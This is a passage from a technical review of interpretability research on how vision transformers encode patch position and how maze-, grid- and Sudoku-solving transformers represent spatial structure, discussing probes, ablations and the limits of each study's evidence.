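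In the earlier study, Mannes trained small vision transformers from scratch using the same recipe but different positional encodings. SSDC rose sharply in the first few layers with learned and sinusoidal encodings, then levelled off or declined. It rose gradually through the network with rotary encoding. SSDC stayed near zero without an encoding, and also when Mannes reshuffled the patches at every training step, which kept the encoding but made it unrelated to location.

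The encoding also affected how much accuracy the models lost on damaged images. Under heavy JPEG compression, the rotary models lost 30% of their accuracy, the learned and sinusoidal models about 43%, and the models without an encoding 65%. The models trained with position vectors on reshuffled patches lost 63%, so adding position vectors is not enough to protect a model.

Mannes suggests that a stable spatial structure provides the protection. Halving a learned encoding after training reduced the rise in SSDC across the first layer from 0.47 to 0.05 and increased the loss caused by compression from 43% to 60%. But halving the encoding also gives the network unfamiliar inputs. The sinusoidal model was about as robust as the learned one, although its SSDC rose by only 0.29, so this measure of structure alone does not determine robustness.

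### Twenty features for rows and columns

Mannes and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream entering layer 2 of the models with a learned encoding. Each autoencoder has 3,840 features and keeps the 64 most active for every patch. For each of the 196 grid positions, they listed the features that were more active there than elsewhere, then kept the one most selective for a row and the one most selective for a column.

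Row selectivity is a feature's average activation in its most active row divided by its average activation over the whole grid. A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 1, one that is equally active in only two rows scores 7, and one that is active in only one row scores 14. The selected features averaged between 5.2 and 9.8, depending on the model and axis.

Many positions shared a feature, so each model had only 18 to 24 distinct features. The main model, trained on labelled photographs, had ten for rows and ten for columns. In each set of ten, nine features each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands covered the grid in order. When the researchers shuffled the patches, the contents moved but the bands stayed in place.

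They then set these features to zero, a few at a time, and trained a probe to identify the exact patch:

| Features set to zero | Probe accuracy (chance 0.5%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| 4 positional | 95.9% |
| 8 positional | 60.5% |
| 12 positional | 44.0% |
| 16 positional | 33.2% |
| All 20 positional | 22.9% |
| 20 random | 99.1% |

The 99.7% is for the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction. The random set is a weak control because the positional features are active on 14% to 31% of tokens, while the median feature is active on fewer than 0.5%. Mannes and colleagues therefore drew further random sets that matched the positional features in how often and how strongly they were active. Zeroing these also left the position probe's results almost unchanged.

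SSDC fell mainly when the last few positional features were removed. This makes sense because a few remaining bands are enough to make nearby patches more similar than distant ones, even after the exact position is hard to read.

Rows and columns were also separable. Zeroing the row features in the main model reduced the R² of a linear probe for the row from 0.990 to 0.515, which on a 14-row grid means the typical error rose from about 0.4 rows to 2.8. The column probe was barely affected. Zeroing the column features reduced the column probe's R² from 0.990 to 0.705 and left the row readable.

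### What the autoencoder missed

Mannes and colleagues repeated the probe experiment on 1,000 images per model, with and without adding back the reconstruction error, the part of each activation that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. With the error restored, only the chosen features change:

| Model | Unedited reconstruction | Features zeroed | Features zeroed, error restored |
|---|---|---|---|
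| Main model | 100.0% | 16.6% | 67.2% |
| DINO | 96.8% | 5.9% | 84.4% |
| AugReg | 99.9% | 28.4% | 93.2% |
| SAM | 100.0% | 8.8% | 57.0% |

(DINO learned from images without labels. AugReg and SAM learned from labelled images with different training methods, and this SAM is not the segmentation model of the same name.)

The drop to 22.9% therefore greatly overstates how much decodable position the 20 features hold. In AugReg, a linear probe can identify 93% of the patches without these features. However, SSDC stayed between 0.07 and 0.25 with the error restored, compared with 0.47 to 0.76 in the unedited models. The features carry most of the similarity between neighbours, but a good deal of less orderly positional information lies outside them.

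### Moving the features between patches

To test whether the classifier uses the features, Mannes and colleagues edited them in the three labelled-image models and measured how often the models classified photographs correctly. They restored the reconstruction error in every case:

| Edit | Main model | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Features from the same patch of another image | 80.8% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
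| Matched random features zeroed | 76.6% | 75.3% | 79.1% |
| Positional features zeroed | 61.5% | 56.6% | 65.2% |
| Features from another patch of the same image | 56.0% | 53.7% | 49.3% |

When the features were taken from the same patch of another image, they still encoded the correct place, and accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points. The features therefore contain little image content that the classifier needs. When they were taken from another patch of the same image, their overall activity was preserved but patches received the wrong place. Accuracy then fell by 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more than it did with the first swap. For one photograph, the main model's answer changed from a coffee pot to a water jug even though no pixel had changed.

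The contrast between the swaps is good evidence that classification depends on the encoded position. This evidence is less specific than the evidence from moving a maze's exit, because we can't predict from the scrambled patches which wrong answer the model will give. The researchers chose the features only for where they were active, so the selection did not guarantee an effect on accuracy.

Swapping in the wrong position did more harm than removing position. One possible reason is that the restored error still contains much of the information about each patch's true position, so a swap gives later layers two conflicting signals.

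Position did not return after it was removed. In the edited SAM, the exact-position probe scored 11.3% at layer 2 and 11.7% at layer 11, compared with 91.3% at layer 11 in the unedited model. The main model is less informative, because its exact-position score falls to 8.1% by layer 11 even without an edit.

### Removing the rotations

The same method works poorly for rotary models. Passing the main rotary model's activations through an autoencoder raised SSDC by up to 0.21 before any edit, and the most selective features scored no more than 3.4. Mannes and colleagues edited the rotations instead. A standard head has 32 rotation planes, 16 for the row and 16 for the column. Setting a plane's angle to zero for all patches removes exactly its positional signal and leaves the rest of the head unchanged.

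They removed the rotations for one axis in every layer and read row and column at layer 4, where guessing would be right 7.1% of the time. Naver ViT-B is the main rotary model, released by Heo and colleagues, and DINOv3 learned from images without labels:

| Model | Rotations removed | Row probe | Column probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver ViT-B | none | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Naver ViT-B | row | 7.8% | 63.4% |
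| Naver ViT-B | column | 71.7% | 7.8% |
| Naver ViT-B | 16 random planes | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| DINOv3 | none | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| DINOv3 | row | 8.2% | 70.3% |
| DINOv3 | column | 81.7% | 8.3% |
| DINOv3 | 16 random planes | 41.2% | 85.0% |

The fall to near chance is expected, because attention treats all rows alike without row rotations, and the shuffling ensures that the contents carry no information about the row. Column position can still be read, which is informative because a network could have combined the two axes so closely that losing one destroyed both.

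A low SSDC does not show that most positional information is gone. In Naver ViT-B, removing the random planes lowered SSDC to 0.05, further than removing either axis did, although both row and column were still readable.

### The border as a reference point

Rotary encoding supplies only the offsets between patches, and these vision transformers have no causal mask, yet the probes can recover absolute rows and columns. Mannes and colleagues found that the main reference point is the edge of the image. At layer 4, the probes identified the row or column of border patches 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 14% to 56% for patches at the centre.

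A patch at the border has neighbours on only one side, so attention there averages over fewer patches. Suppose a head attends equally to a patch, its left and right neighbours, and the class token, an extra token that collects information for the final answer. The class token gets a quarter of the weight when the patch is inside the row and a third when it is at the end. Even without the class token, the average at the end of the row would vary more, because it would cover two patches instead of three. Later layers can pass this difference inwards, much as convolutional layers spread the effect of zero padding.

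The extra tokens do not appear to be the reference point, since accuracy at the border stayed between 72% and 91% when the researchers blocked attention from the patches to these tokens. The tokens do contribute to the early spatial structure, especially in DINOv3, which has a class token and four register tokens. Blocking attention to them lowered DINOv3's SSDC at layer 4 from 0.95 to 0.19.

### Position that comes back

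In a rotary model, removing position from the early layers need not remove it from the later ones. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in layers 0 to 5, switched them on again from layer 6, and measured SSDC on entry to layer 11. They report it on a scale from no rotations to the unedited model:

normalised SSDC = (observed − floor) / (intact − floor)

The four models recovered to scores between 0.50 and 0.71. In Naver ViT-B, the intact SSDC is 0.40 and the floor is close to zero, so a score of 0.71 corresponds to an SSDC of about 0.29.

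Models build this structure at different depths. Naver ViT-B reached 0.48 with rotations only in the first six layers and 0.71 with rotations only in the last six. DINOv3 showed the opposite pattern, reaching 0.85 with the first six and 0.50 with the last six.

The 50% to 71% recovery is for the similarity between patches, and the probe's ability to read coordinates recovered less. When the researchers removed only the row rotations or only the column rotations from layers 0 to 5, the probe had regained by layer 11 between 21% and 47% of its accuracy above the floor.

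Classification accuracy also partly recovered when only the first six layers lacked rotations. Naver ViT-B scored 84.6% with all rotations, 38.8% with none, and 70.5% without them in the first six layers. The smaller Naver ViT-S scored 81.3%, 24.0% and 48.7% in the same three conditions.

Mannes and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They kept one head's rotations off in layers 6 to 11, with the other heads' rotations on, and ranked the heads by how much SSDC fell. Testing one axis at a time showed that most of the top heads help restore mainly rows or mainly columns. The intervention on head 6 of Naver ViT-B lowered the row probe's score by 5.2 percentage points and the column probe's by 0.1. For head 2 of DINOv3, the row score fell by 0.9 points and the column score by 9.3. The top head in Naver ViT-S had no measurable effect on either.

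In the three rotary models with a classifier, removing rotations from the head ranked highest by SSDC lowered accuracy the most. The drops were 4.3, 7.6 and 5.7 points, each about one point more than for the next head. An uninformative ranking would place the most important head first in all three models with a probability of 1 in 864. Replacing the head's rotations with those for shuffled positions lowered accuracy nearly as much, so the drop is not simply a reaction to missing rotations.

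These heads apply their rotations in every run, including those in which no position information is missing, so the experiment does not show that they exist to repair lost position. In the undamaged models, removing the same head's rotations lowered performance by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, and removing some other heads' rotations lowered it more. Each "head" in this experiment is a group of six heads with the same number and separate weights. The results show that later layers compute position again, and that some groups of heads matter more than others when the earlier layers have not computed it.

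### A model with both encodings

The hybrid model has a learned encoding at the input and rotations in every layer, so the two can be compared within one set of weights. With the rotations off, SSDC stayed close to normal up to layer 6, then fell to 0.09 by layer 11, compared with 0.43 in the intact model. With the learned encoding removed, SSDC started near zero and climbed to 0.42. The learned encoding therefore supplies the early spatial structure, and the rotations supply the late structure. Switching off the rotations raised the accuracy of the exact-position probe at layer 4 from 85.1% to 88.6%, but classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. This model therefore needs more than probe-readable position at layer 4 to classify well. The classifier may still use the learned encoding. Later layers may need position after the early structure has faded, or their heads may depend on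 the offsets that rotations provide and be unable to calculate them from stored coordinates. The experiment also can't separate the loss of position from the disturbance caused by switching off rotations that were present throughout training, and Mannes and colleagues report no shuffled-rotation control for the hybrid. A 3.5-point rise in probe accuracy in one model is too little to suggest that rotations generally obscure position.

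### How far the comparison reaches

Most of the models differ in training as well as encoding. The best-matched pair is DeiT-III, which has a learned encoding, and Naver ViT-B. They share a training recipe and classify about 84.6% of the test images correctly. On entry to layer 0, SSDC is 0.57 in DeiT-III and 0.03 in Naver ViT-B, so the training recipe does not explain the difference in where spatial structure begins. Mannes and colleagues make no claim about which family relies more on position, because they did not train an autoencoder on DeiT-III and they edited features in one family and rotations in the other.

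*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) separately supports this difference across depth. The study predicted horizontal position from single entries of the activation vector, using microscope images with no natural left or right. In DINOv2, which has a learned encoding, many entries carried position at the start of the network and fewer did later. In DINOv3, which has a rotary encoding, position became more readable with depth. The final activations of several supervised models contained much less position information than those of the DINO series, so the training objective affects how far into the network position persists.

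Mannes and colleagues studied models of small or standard size, mostly with images of 224×224 pixels. At 320×320, SSDC in the last layer fell by about a third in three rotary models, while accuracy hardly changed. Classification is also an easy test of spatial reasoning, because an object's label doesn't depend on where it is in the image.

In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) used a task in which location matters more, matching points between two views of a scene. Setting the positional encoding to zero raised the average error from 12.6 to 38.1 in DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 51.9 in DINOv3. When they instead applied the same shuffle to the positions in both images, the error fell in all seven models with an absolute encoding but rose to about 60 in both rotary models. This fits the behaviour of the shuffled position tables described above. Scrambled position vectors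 can still serve as labels shared by the two images, but rotary encoding has no such labels and loses the offsets it depends on.

### Separating position from content by averaging

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content without an autoencoder. For patch p of image x, it divides the activation into three parts:

a(p, x) = m + s(p) + c(p, x)

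Here m is the average activation over all images and patches, s(p) is the average at patch p minus m, and c(p, x) is the remainder, which the study treats as content. Suppose one entry of the activation averages 2 overall and 5 at the top-left patch. If its value there is 4 in a particular image, then m is 2, s is 3 and c is −1.

As a check on the separation, the study reports that a linear probe could not read position from the content part. But the content part averages zero at every patch by construction, so the *LEACE* result already guarantees that a linear probe will fail. The content part could still encode position nonlinearly, for example through a variance that changes towards the border.

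The method then examines what attention compares. If W is the product of a head's query and key matrices, a singular value decomposition rewrites the score between activations a and b, before scaling, as

aᵀWb = Σᵢ σᵢ (a·uᵢ)(b·vᵢ)

Each term is a separate channel of strength σᵢ that compares one direction in the query token with one direction in the key token. Substituting the three parts for a and b shows how much of a channel's strength comes from comparing content with content, content with position, or position with position.

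The study examined a supervised vision transformer and DINOv2. In both, interactions involving content made up most of the total, and many channels and whole heads specialised in one kind of interaction. DINOv2's 256 positional vectors s(p) kept the form of a two-dimensional sheet through all layers, but the supervised model's collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. Mannes and colleagues saw a similar loss in their main model, where the accuracy of the exact-position probe fell from 95.1% at layer 4 to 44.7% at layer 6.

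The averages and the autoencoder features describe different portions of the positional code. Subtracting s(p) removes all the position a linear probe could read, whereas zeroing the 18 to 24 features leaves 57% to 93% of patches identifiable once the reconstruction error is added back. The features are easier to interpret because each marks a band of rows or columns, and the swaps show that classification depends on them. The averaging study changed no activations, so the large share of content in attention does not mean that position matters little to the output.

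Combining the two methods by swapping s(p) between patches at layer 2 would provide missing evidence. The swap would move all the linearly readable position, including what the autoencoder missed, so its effect on accuracy would show how much of that position the classifier uses. The analysis of attention channels is harder to extend to rotary models. Rotary encoding inserts the rotation R(n−m) between the query and key matrices, so W differs for every offset and a single set of channels cannot describe the head.

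## What maze and grid transformers store about places

An image patch has only one position, because the token's place on the grid is also the place it shows. A maze written as a list of connections separates the two. It also adds a fact that no single cell token contains, namely whether a passage joins two cells. Suppose the eighth connection in a list joins (0,0) to (0,1), and the token for (0,0) has index 29. A probe could look for three kinds of information, and each would support a different claim:

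| Information | Example | Claim that a successful probe supports |
|---|---|---|
| Where the token is | This token has index 29. | The network can distinguish tokens by their order. |
| Which place it names | This token stands for row 0, column 0. | The network has a map of the grid, which all mazes share. |
| How places connect | In this maze, a passage joins (0,0) and (0,1). | The network represents this particular maze. |

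A network can learn the grid's layout during training and store it in its weights, but it has to read each maze's passages from the input. With only the layout, it could move straight toward the exit, but its path might cross walls.

### Two maze solvers

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* examines two causal transformers that read each maze as a shuffled list of connections, with one token per cell. The researchers trained hallway (1.2 million parameters, 6 layers) on mazes without forks, which only require following a corridor, and jirpy (9.6 million parameters, 12 layers) on mazes with many forks.

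They then tested both on mazes with forks but no loops, using 256 mazes of each size. The networks wrote each path one token at a time, and nothing prevented them from making illegal steps:

| Network | Grid | Reached the target | Obeyed the walls throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| jirpy | 6×6 | 99.2% | 84.0% |
| jirpy | 7×7 | 98.4% | 29.7% |
| hallway | 6×6 | 94.5% | 37.5% |
| hallway | 7×7 | 76.6% | 41.4% |

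On the 7×7 mazes, more than two thirds of jirpy's paths reached the target but included at least one illegal step. The densely connected mazes in its training data covered at most a 6×6 area. The larger mazes therefore disrupted its handling of walls much more than its ability to reach the target.

### Decoding a whole maze from one token

The researchers looked for jirpy's representation of the walls at a single token, the marker that opens the path. This marker follows the connection list, the start and the target, and it names no cell, so attention must have brought any information about the maze there. They trained one linear probe for each cell and each of the four directions, and predicted a wall whenever

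R · p(x, y, direction) > 0.5

where R is the residual stream at the marker and p is the probe's direction. A 6×6 maze needs 144 such probes per layer. Since a connection can occur anywhere in the shuffled list, the probes can succeed only if the network turns it into much the same change in R wherever it occurs.

The probes were most accurate at layer 2, where on average they classified over 90% of jirpy's walls and openings correctly. Answering "wall" at the outer edge and "open" everywhere else would already be right 65% of the time, because the outer edge is always closed and 35 of the 60 boundaries between neighbouring cells are open in a 6×6 maze without loops. At an average accuracy of exactly 90%, about seven of the 60 inner boundaries would be wrong, so the claim that one token contains the entire maze is approximate unless the accuracy is close to 100%.

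The same probes found no clear representation of the maze in hallway. *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a poster on the project by Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, concludes that learning to solve mazes produces a world model but learning to follow paths does not. But the networks differ in more than their mazes. Jirpy is deeper, its vectors are twice as long, and its training rewarded only correct path tokens, while hallway learned to predict every token in the input. Training a network of jirpy's size on corridors, with jirpy's training objective, would isolate the effect of the mazes.

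In a wider set of networks, the maze's walls could be linearly decoded from this token in the best solvers, but some other networks solved mazes well without such a linear map. The map therefore seems to be associated with good performance but not necessary for it.

### Neighbouring cells in embeddings and attention

Training also moves the token vectors of nearby cells closer together. The researchers compared the distance between two cells' token vectors with the number of grid steps between the cells in both networks. In hallway, the two were correlated at short distances. The researchers argue that proximity in the sequence can't fully explain this because the list of connections is shuffled. However, shuffling moves each connection as a unit, so the list still indicates which cells are neighbours.

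These vectors can reveal which places the tokens name, but they contain no information about the walls of a particular maze. The token for (2,3) starts with the same vector whether or not a passage leads from it to (2,4).

To find where hallway uses connections, the researchers estimated how much each attention head contributes directly to the correct next token c:

C = average of LayerNorm(h) · (E(c) − r)

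Here h is the head's output, E(c) is the vector for the correct token, and r is the average vector of all other tokens. They used these scores to choose heads for closer study. Head 3 in the last layer, which they call an adjacency head, attends mostly to cells one legal step from the current position.

Some of the head's attention also goes to cells that are three, five or a larger odd number of steps away along the maze's passages. Some of these may be neighbouring cells behind walls. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, neighbouring cells have opposite colours and each step changes the colour, so any legal route between two neighbours has an odd number of steps. The head would then be following mostly the maze's connections and, to a small extent, the grid's layout.

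Hallway has an adjacency head but no decodable map of the walls. It may not need such a map, because the connection list is available to attention when the network writes the path. Another head in the same layer attends to recent occurrences of the current cell, and in the list, the cell next to such an occurrence is a legal neighbour. Hallway could look up each step this way without gathering the whole maze in one token. The study did not test this explanation.

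### The jump in performance and the failed interventions

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024) applied the wall probes to copies of jirpy saved at different points in training. The probes improved most during the periods when maze solving also improved most sharply. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* presents it as a main result that the map improved at the same time as generalization jumped.

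The timing is consistent with the map helping jirpy solve mazes, but the map and the maze-solving ability could instead have a common cause. For example, a network has to identify which two cells each connection joins before it can either represent the walls or follow the passages, so learning to do this could improve both measures at once.

An intervention could distinguish these possibilities. If jirpy uses the wall map, moving the activation along the probe direction for one wall should make the model write a path through the new opening or around the new wall. The 2023 study published no such test and left ablations of the attention heads to future work. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to steer maze transformers along probe directions failed, perhaps because two features shared each connection. Probes can decode the connections from jirpy's activations, but the evidence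 does not show that the network uses the directions the probes found.

### Inferring coordinates from random walks

When each cell has its own token, a probe can identify a cell's row by memorising which row each token belongs to. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) avoided this by giving the 16 cells of a 4×4 grid new two-letter names in every sequence. They trained a network with GPT-2 small's architecture on a million random walks of 120 steps. Each walk is written as cell names alternating with directions, as in "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef".

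The name "ef" contains no information about place. The network can locate the cell only by adding up the moves, which put it one column to the right of "ab" and one row down, but this gives only a relative position. Distinguishing column 0 from column 1 also requires information about the edges, for example that the walk has covered four different columns.

A linear probe predicted a cell's x and y coordinates from the activations at the cell's name. The probe's R² rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8, where the typical error was about 0.3 cells on a 4×4 grid. By layer 7, the two directions along which the activations varied most lined up with the grid's axes.

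Baumgartner and colleagues call the code Cartesian because the probe's x and y directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude. Almost any two unrelated directions would therefore be nearly perpendicular. The angle does rule out both coordinates lying along one shared direction.

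The network also transferred to larger grids, predicting a valid next step 98.3% of the time on 5×5 grids. On grids of the training size, its accuracy was 100% after two or three steps of the walk, fell to 71% at around 11 steps, and recovered to over 96% beyond 30. Over the same range, its preference for reversing the last move faded. The researchers suggest that it starts with the simple rule of reversing the last move and switches to a map once the walk provides enough information.

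### Grouping cells by the moves they allow

In layers 11 and 12 of the same network, the most visible pattern is no longer the grid. The activations group cells by the moves that are possible from them:

| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | east, south | east, south, west | east, south, west | south, west |
| row 1 | north, east, south | all four | all four | north, south, west |
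| row 2 | north, east, south | all four | all four | north, south, west |
| row 3 | north, east | north, east, west | north, east, west | north, west |

The 16 cells form nine groups. Each corner is its own group, the two cells between the corners on each edge form a group, and the four central cells form another. This is local information about connectivity, which identifies the exits from a cell but not which of the four central cells the walk has reached.

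Both kinds of organization can appear in one network because coordinates determine the available moves. For example, a move west is possible whenever the column is greater than 0, and a feed-forward layer can compute this from a linear code for the column. The available moves don't determine the coordinates, since a cell with four exits could be any of the central four.

The training task may also explain why the pattern changes with depth. After a cell's name, the network has to predict a direction, and in a random walk every available direction is equally likely. The four central cells require the same prediction, so the last layers can represent them similarly without making that prediction worse. After a direction, however, the network has to predict the name of the cell the walk has reached, so it must distinguish that cell from the others. This account fits the results, although Baumgartner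 and colleagues did not test it directly. The last layers may also still encode coordinates along activation directions with less variation, which their plots would not show.

### Which causal tests support the map

Baumgartner and colleagues tested the network on loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", where the correct continuation is "aa". One layer at a time, they set the activations of every direction token except the last to zero and left the cell names unchanged. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in the early layers and 100% at layer 8 or later. For a simple step forward and back, accuracy reached 100% by layer 2.

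The network therefore needs the list of past moves in its early layers, but from layer 8 on it can finish the task without the list. The researchers conclude that by then it has combined the moves into a self-sufficient map. But the final token might already contain the answer "aa" by layer 8, in which case the network would no longer need the past moves, with or without a map. A direct test of the map would be to change only the decoded column of a cell and check whether the network outputs the neighbouring cell instead.

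A second experiment tested how the network represents a single move. The researchers took the layer 1 activation at the final direction token of one walk and put it into another walk whose final direction was different. In 97.4% of trials, the network then named the cell reached by moving in the first walk's direction from the second walk's current cell. In 2.2%, it named the first walk's correct cell. So the activation carries a direction that the network can apply at a new place.

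The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers replaced. The study describes it both as the attention output and as the full output of layer 1. The full output still contains the direction word's own vector, so replacing it would be much like replacing the word. In either case, the experiment shows that the network uses the direction of a move, but it does not test whether the network uses the x and y coordinates that the probe found.

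### Planning without a visible coordinate map

Baumgartner and colleagues also trained two networks to write shortest paths. Before each question, the first received a walk that visited all 16 cells once. It solved every such problem but none with walks of other lengths. Its activations for cells on opposite sides of the grid's horizontal midline were almost the same.

The failure at other lengths may be due more to sequence index than to space. Because the walks had a fixed length, the question always began at the same index, and the network's method could have depended on the learned position vectors there.

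The researchers made the second network by training the first one further on random walks of 10 to 50 steps. It reached over 97% accuracy on walks of those lengths and 42.2% on 5×5 grids, but its activations never formed the clean grid seen in the network trained on random walks alone. When the researchers removed the past directions, its accuracy recovered gradually with depth instead of jumping at layer 8.

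They conclude that networks trained to reach goals keep tracing the path instead of using a stable map. But the comparison between the two curves is uneven, because completing a loop requires only one cell name, while writing a shortest path requires a series of tokens, and the network may return to the original walk for each one.

Jirpy also shows that training on shortest paths does not always prevent a network from forming a map. Its training rewarded only the path, as in the two shortest-path networks, yet the maze's walls could be decoded from its activations. This may be because a maze network has to track which neighbouring cells connect, since the same coordinates can come with different walls. On an open grid all neighbouring cells connect, so coordinates are enough.

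### A Sudoku network organized by rows, columns and boxes

Sudoku connects cells through rules rather than passages. Two cells in the same row, column or 3×3 box can't contain the same digit. Each cell belongs to three of these 27 groups.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer causal transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Every move is one token that names both a cell and a digit, so there are 729 of them. The network completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly. The researchers probed the marker that follows the initial clues, using three kinds of target:

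| Target | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit a cell contains | 81 | about 80% |
| Which digits are still possible in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Which digits a row, column or box contains | 243 | 100% |

The first result is surprising because the input explicitly gives the contents of every filled cell. It also differs from earlier work on Othello, in which probes for individual squares succeeded.

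The rules explain the difference. For a given cell and digit, let r, c and b equal 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 otherwise. The digit is still possible in an empty cell only if

r + c + b = 0

A linear probe can check this by adding three directions and applying a threshold. But the same sum can't reliably identify what a filled cell contains. If the cell contains 5, the sum for 5 is 3, but the sum for 7 is also 3 if 7 occurs elsewhere in the same row, column and box. Kniazev and Fijalkow point to a related ambiguity, in which a digit is present in all three groups but the cell is empty.

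The probe directions support this explanation. For a fixed digit at layer 6, the directions for two cells have an average cosine of about 0.33 if the cells share one group, about 0.65 if they share two, and close to 0 if they share none. The values would be 1/3, 2/3 and 0 if each direction were the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, one for each of the cell's groups.

The activation's size may also matter, since its 576 numbers are enough for 243 perpendicular directions but not for 729. Even though the probe failed, the network may still have access to the contents of the cells, because the clue tokens contain them and attention can return to those tokens.

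### Does the Sudoku network use this code?

Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the activation to indicate that the predicted digit was already in the cell's row, column and box. They took the activation from the next step, after the digit had been placed in the cell, and copied its components along the three probe directions into the original activation. At layer 4, this lowered the original prediction's score by about 25 points, from an average of 16.8, and changed the network's first choice in over 99% of cases. About three quarters of the new choices were valid moves on the original board.

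This is evidence of use, but it is less specific than the 99% suggests. Edits in the earliest layers changed the first choice in 95% to 99% of cases, even though the stable code for rows, columns and boxes appears only at layer 4. The activation from the next step may also encode that the network has just made this move, which could discourage it from repeating the move. Edits using random directions, or directions for an unrelated digit, would be a useful comparison.

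Some attention heads in the middle layers concentrate on one box, or on three neighbouring rows or columns, and lower the scores of digits already present there. The researchers replaced the output of three such heads, one at a time, with its average over many puzzles. The scores of illegal moves in that head's region rose by 0.94 to 1.69 points, while those in a comparable region fell slightly. The network therefore uses these heads to apply the constraints between cells.

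In the last layer, the researchers found 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell, with one or two neurons for each of the 81 cells. Each neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about 3 points. In 98.8% of cases, the correct digit already scores higher than the other eight, so the neuron mainly determines which cell the network fills next.

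On boards with two such cells, removing the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill lowered the probability of that move by 0.59, while the score for the other cell hardly changed. As in the random-walk network, the middle layers represent relations the task depends on, and the last layers organize them according to the next output.

### Choosing what to probe for

Earlier work on Othello also showed that a probe's success can depend on how its target is labelled. Researchers first used nonlinear probes for black and white pieces to recover the board from a network's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found that linear probes could recover it when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A black piece is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so one fixed direction for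 "mine" can't also identify black pieces throughout the game.

A probe with the right target can still fail because its threshold is wrong. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their row, column and box probes later in the solution, the proportion of exact matches fell towards zero. The probes had learned their thresholds on boards with few digits, but by the end most digits are present in most groups. With their directions unchanged, the probes in the middle layers still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly, so the network still encoded which digits were present and only the thresholds needed adjusting.

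A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of probe could not recover this target at this token and layer. Before concluding that the information is absent, researchers can try other targets derived from the task's rules or from the network's next output. Trying many targets makes an accidental success more likely, so researchers still need to run controls on new data and test whether the network uses the information the probe recovered.

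This also changes how to interpret the failure of the wall probes in hallway. A network that follows corridors does not need to represent all the walls at the start of the path. At each step it needs the next cell along the corridor, so a probe trained to read that cell from the activations at each path token would better match what the network has to compute.

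## Learned and rotary encodings inside two maze solvers

Researchers could decode walls from the earlier maze transformers, but they could not change the networks' paths by editing activations along the probes' directions. Spies and colleagues studied two networks, one with a learned encoding and one with a rotary encoding, and changed paths using features from sparse autoencoders.

### The mazes and the two networks

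The mazes come from a randomized depth-first search that never closes a loop, so there is only one route between any two cells. A loop-free maze that includes all n cells of a grid has n − 1 connections. At four tokens per connection, the list grows quickly with the size of the maze:

| Grid | Connections | Tokens in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 24 | 96 |
| 6×6 | 35 | 140 |
| 7×7 | 48 | 192 |

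The training data combined fully connected 5×5 mazes with sparsely connected 6×6 ones, each occupying part of a 7×7 grid. All 49 cell tokens therefore appeared during training, so a full 7×7 maze gives the network a longer list but no new tokens.

Spies and colleagues trained many transformers with different settings and chose the most accurate one for each encoding. They nicknamed the two networks Stan and Terry:

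| | Stan | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Positional encoding | learned | rotary |
| Layers | 6 | 6 |
| Length of each token's vector | 512 | 512 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Parameters | 19,225,660 | 18,963,516 |
| Mazes solved | 96.6% | 94.3% |

Stan has exactly 512 × 512 more parameters than Terry, all of them in its position table. The attention matrices must therefore have the same total size, which makes each of Terry's four heads twice as wide as each of Stan's eight.

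### From four tokens to one semicolon

Suppose the eleventh connection in a list joins (4,4) and (4,5). The token for (4,4) has index 41, the connecting symbol 42, the token for (4,5) 43, and the semicolon 44. The semicolon's starting vector contains no information about either cell, but attention in the first layer adds information about both. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the token one place back, the token three places back, or both. Here those are the tokens for (4,5) and (4,4).

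Stan's heads divide this work between even and odd cells, which alternate like the colours of a chessboard. A cell is even if its row and column add up to an even number. Every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. Head 3 attends mostly to the even cell, here (4,4), and head 7 to the odd one. Head 5 often splits its attention between the two and sometimes takes over from head 7. The division works whichever cell comes first in the list, because head 3 can find the even cell either one or three places back.

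Spies and colleagues used head 3's weights to calculate two terms of its attention score, one comparing the tokens' contents and the other their positions. The content term is high between a semicolon and the even cells. The position term is high for certain nearby positions and repeats every fourth index, which probably explains why the head attends one and three places back. Stan had to learn this pattern across its table of position vectors, whereas Terry's rotation automatically gives an offset of three the same effect at every index.

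What these heads add to the semicolon's vector is the sum

Σ aₕ꜀ Wₕ t꜀

over the three heads h and the two cells c. Here t꜀ is the cell's token vector, aₕ꜀ is the attention that head h pays to it, and Wₕ is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. Each pair of cells gives a different sum, so the semicolon's vector can identify the connection. Terry's heads also seem to prefer even or odd cells, but only within particular regions of the maze, and the pattern is less clear.

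### How autoencoders and decision trees found the connections

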